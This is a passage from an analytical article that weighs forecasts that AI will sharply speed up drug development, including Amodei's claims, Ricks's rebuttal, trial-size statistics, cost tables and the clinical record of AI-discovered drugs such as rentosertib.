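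| What becomes faster | Before trials, years | Waiting for patients, years | Everything else, years | Total, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Discovery, 3 times faster | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Discovery, 10 times faster | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Waiting halved, discovery unchanged | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Discovery 3 times faster, waiting halved | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
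| Discovery 10 times faster, waiting halved | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

Five years is possible on these assumptions, but only with a tenfold gain in the four years of work before trials and a twofold gain elsewhere. The tenfold gain is less likely because that work includes toxicity tests in animals, which take months however good the software is.

The example also overstates how much AI can speed up drug development, because it assumes discovery takes 40% of the time. If the usual 31 months of nonclinical work come before a median of ten years of clinical development, nonclinical work takes only about a fifth of the total, and eliminating it would make the whole process 1.26 times as fast.

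Manufacturing is harder to fit into the formula, which assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. Companies usually prepare large-scale production while phase 3 is still running, so faster manufacturing brings the launch forward only if manufacturing would otherwise have delayed it.

### Amodei's argument

The only part of a trial that these calculations shorten is patient recruitment. Amodei thinks trials themselves could become much shorter.

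Anthropic's CEO has repeated his forecast several times. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported the September version. He made the boldest version on 10 November, in a video for investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. He said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026).

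Amodei set out the reasoning in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that plans and directs experiments, whereas sceptics think of it as a tool for analysing data that others have collected. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, typically a new method such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of talented people make these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If a lack of insight is what limits progress, millions of copies of a very capable AI could find such methods at least ten times as fast.

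Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well would need far less testing.

The statistics support him on this point. For a trial that compares average results in two equal groups, the usual rule of thumb is:

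n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, σ measures how much patients vary, and δ is the difference the drug makes. A trial needs about 400 people in each group if the drug's effect is a fifth of the variation between patients, but only 100 if the effect is twice as large. If patients enrol at the same rate, the smaller trial fills in a quarter of the time, which would cut the three years of waiting in the example to nine months.

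Safety sets a lower limit on trial size, though. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000. A study of 100 people taking it has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. To have a 95% chance, researchers must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

Some effects also take years to appear. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to a passage quoted on the site of the science magazine Asimov Press. Researchers have to wait for bones to break, and a better drug lengthens the wait because fewer treated patients have fractures. They could measure bone density instead, which changes sooner, but regulators would first have to accept it as a substitute for fractures.

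Amodei cites the Covid vaccines, which took nine months to be approved, and thinks two months would have been enough. They are a good example of how quickly regulators and companies can work, but the virus was also spreading so fast that the trials could count enough infections within months. A trial to prevent Alzheimer's takes longer because it has to start with healthy people and wait for some of them to decline.

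His November forecast also goes further than the essay. In 2024 he expected some rare, hard-to-treat cancers to remain, and he predicted better treatment for heart disease rather than an end to it. He supported the cancer forecast by noting that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% to 87% over 50 to 100 years. The reduction of 95% or more that he considered possible would take about 150 years, so compressing a century of ordinary progress into a decade would not quite be enough.

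Amodei also acknowledged in the essay that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Fuchs makes much the same point when he says the "bottleneck is biology", but they differ over how long that minimum is. Amodei thinks about a year from start to finish might be enough for a very good drug.

### Ricks's reply

Ricks replied publicly on 11 November that the vision would be "amazing" but was "not likely", because the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and randomised proof in people is "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. Marcus (2026) quotes the full reply in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*.

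Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, collected many harsher replies. The more useful replies came from people who expect a lot from AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, called the goal impossible within ten years. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, thought advanced cancer could realistically become a chronic disease like HIV, but noted that a drug entering trials now will reach patients in the 2030s.

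Kirchuk's point is the hardest for Amodei to answer. At the median pace, even a perfect drug that began its first trial on the day of the video would be approved in late 2036, just as the decade ended. For the forecast to come true, trials would have to become several times faster and the right drugs would have to be found within the next few years, for four groups of diseases at once.

Both men have interests in the matter, which aren't evidence for or against their views. Amodei was selling shares, and Ricks runs a company whose strength is in large trials and factories. It would lose much of its advantage if a small firm could prove within a year that a drug works. Drugs with very large effects would be good evidence for Amodei's view, as would cell models that correctly predicted phase 2 results before the trials. There is little sign of either so far, though his argument concerns AI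 that is more capable than the systems that designed the drugs now in trials.

### Why the odds may matter more than the speed

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* criticises an interview with Amodei for confusing how fast a trial runs with how likely the drug is to succeed. A company can improve either without the other, and running a bad drug's trials twice as fast only makes it fail sooner.

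If 10% of the drugs that enter trials win approval, a company needs to test an average of ten for each approval. Raising the share to 15% lowers that number to 6.7, so the company can get the same number of new drugs from a third fewer candidates, or 50% more new drugs from the same number of candidates.

The effect of an improvement also depends on where in development it occurs. The table below combines cost figures from Sertkaya and colleagues with clinical success rates from Norstella, both cited in the opening section. The costs are cash costs that include failures but exclude the cost of capital.

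| Change | Drugs entering phase 1 per approval | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | $695m |
| Preclinical work at half the cost | 15 | $564m |
| Phase 1 success up by half, from 47% to 70.5% | 10 | $572m |
| Phase 2 success up by half, from 28% to 42% | 10 | $523m |

The improvement in phase 2 saves the most because a company that picks better targets wastes less money on phase 2 and all the earlier stages. Halving the cost of preclinical work saves about as much as the improvement in phase 1, but it does not reduce the number of patients in trials of drugs that fail.

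Faster development has financial benefits that the table leaves out. At a cost of capital of 11% a year, a dollar spent ten years before approval has cost the company $2.84 by the time of approval, and a dollar spent five years before has cost $1.69. Patents generally last 20 years from filing, so a year saved in development can also mean another year of sales without competition, which for a drug like tirzepatide would be worth more than everything in the table.

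For Lilly as a whole, however, speed alone will not solve the problem Rau worries about. If AI doubles the number of drug candidates but their chances of success stay the same, Lilly will have to pay for twice as many trials, and most will still fail. If those chances improved, Lilly would get more drugs from the same budget.

Slow trials may also limit how much AI can improve a drug's odds of success. Asimov Press points out that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can produce high-quality drug candidates, and laboratory robots cannot supply those data.

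### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The most widely cited evidence comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Its consultants Meier, Markey and van Langen present it in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* as a first analysis of the field. The figures are in a paper by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 biotechs built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded, or about 87%. Of the ten that had finished phase 2, four succeeded, according to the summary in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

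Drugs developed with AI have had an 87% success rate in phase 1, well above the historical range of about 40% to 65%, but their 40% success rate in phase 2 is close to normal. The usual interpretation is that AI makes better molecules but does not choose better targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that success in phase 1 depends mainly on the design of the molecule, and success in phase 2 on the biology of the target.

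The samples are too small to support all of that. With 21 successes out of 24 in phase 1, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, so the advantage in that phase is probably real for this group of drugs. With four out of ten in phase 2, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI might make no difference or might double the odds of success. Ten ordinary drugs with Norstella's 28% success rate would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

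The label "AI-discovered" is also broad. The 75 drugs included vaccines, compounds aimed at targets that AI had suggested, and existing drugs for which AI had found a new use. A drug that people have already taken for another disease is likely to pass a safety trial regardless of AI's contribution. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and that some companies used the label when AI had helped only to find the lead compound.

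AI companies have also tended to choose easier problems. As *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes, critics point out that most of these companies' programmes involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional one of the same type, for the same disease and with a similarly well-understood target.

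People outside the companies use the label even more loosely. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes a cancer vaccine that enthusiasts on social media presented as discovered with AI. The vaccine's phase 1 trial began in September 2022, after years of preclinical work and before ChatGPT's release.

The sample should grow slowly. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, BCG counted only 67 AI-discovered drugs among 6,147 in clinical development, or about 1%. ProMarket reports that the first AI-designed drugs are only now reaching phase 3. Until several have finished it, nobody can say whether the good phase 1 results lead to more approvals.

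### Rentosertib and the failures

The best single case is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, the company to which Lilly agreed in March 2026 to pay $115 million upfront. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs gradually scar for unknown reasons. Insilico used its software to pick the target, an enzyme called TNIK, from data on patients' tissue, and then to generate and improve the molecule. Most drugs in the BCG analysis don't test AI on both steps.

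In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 21 sites in China took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules, and the drug was well tolerated, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. In the results *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost an average of 20.

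A gain is remarkable in a disease that usually gets steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 people, and the plausible ranges for the true change overlap, at 11 to 186 millilitres on the drug and −116 to 76 millilitres on placebo. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. A larger and longer trial in several countries would show whether the effect lasts.

Rentosertib also helps to check the claims about speed. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the time from choosing the target to optimising the lead at about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. That is roughly three times as fast, well short of the tenfold gain in the example above. Rentosertib is also one company's best-known project, and slower projects attract less attention. The drug entered phase 1 in 2021 and took about four years to reach published phase 2a results.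 Sertkaya and colleagues put the average for phases 1 and 2 together at 3.7 years, so AI evidently did not make the trials much faster.

*AI in Drug Discovery* lists several programmes that went worse. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Exscientia stopped work on one cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that kind did not work well. The problem there seems to have been the choice of target, and the molecule itself may have been excellent.

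AI does not guarantee safety either. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software and machine learning, halted a drug called SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from treatment-related causes, according to IntuitionLabs. Nine in ten drugs in the industry fail, so a handful of failures proves little. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers of DSP-1181 dropped it after phase 1 although it appeared safe. Companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons, so a stopped programme does not always mean the science failed.

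Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that grew out of DeepMind's work on protein structure, may eventually provide a better test because it has more computing and stronger models than most biotechs. It does not appear to have reported results from a human trial, and its evidence so far consists of deals. In *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Dubach takes the expansion of its partnership with Novartis as a sign that the early work impressed Novartis's scientists. That is reasonable, but those scientists were judging molecules in a laboratory, where most drugs that fail in phase 2 also looked good.

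### Finding patients faster

If waiting for patients takes up about half of Lilly's clinical development time, faster recruitment may be the easiest way to shorten it. There is little evidence that AI can speed up recruitment. Across the industry, recruitment slowed in 2025, according to IQVIA, even as companies were adopting AI tools. It might have slowed further without them, but that would be hard to show.

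Lilly's best example relies mainly on methods other than AI. For a study on preventing Alzheimer's, the company assessed more than 80,000 people through remote consultations and central screening. Volunteers first had a consultation and a blood test. Only those whose results suggested a high risk of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's, had a PET scan, which is much more expensive. Recruitment is complete, and participants have finished treatment and entered follow-up. DeepTech深科技's account of the interview with Ricks credits telemedicine and the order of the tests, not AI.

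Differences in trial enrolment between countries also suggest that organisation matters more than software. Ricks said that about 4% of cancer patients in the United States take part in trials, compared with more than 25% in Spain and Australia. Hospitals in all three countries can buy the same AI tools. If American hospitals enrolled patients at the Spanish rate, trials would have six times as many patients, far more than needed to halve the wait in the example.

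AI could still help by searching medical records for suitable patients and by shortening the paperwork. Constantin quotes a letter to investors in which Anthropic's founders wrote that their technology can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". Even if checking the reports then takes weeks, that would save time, but only at the end of a trial that has already run for years.

A company could measure the software's effect on recruitment fairly easily by randomly choosing half of a trial's hospitals to use it and comparing how many eligible patients each half enrolled per month. It would have the result within a year or so, long before anyone knew whether the drug worked. Lilly runs enough large trials to do this but does not appear to have published such a comparison.
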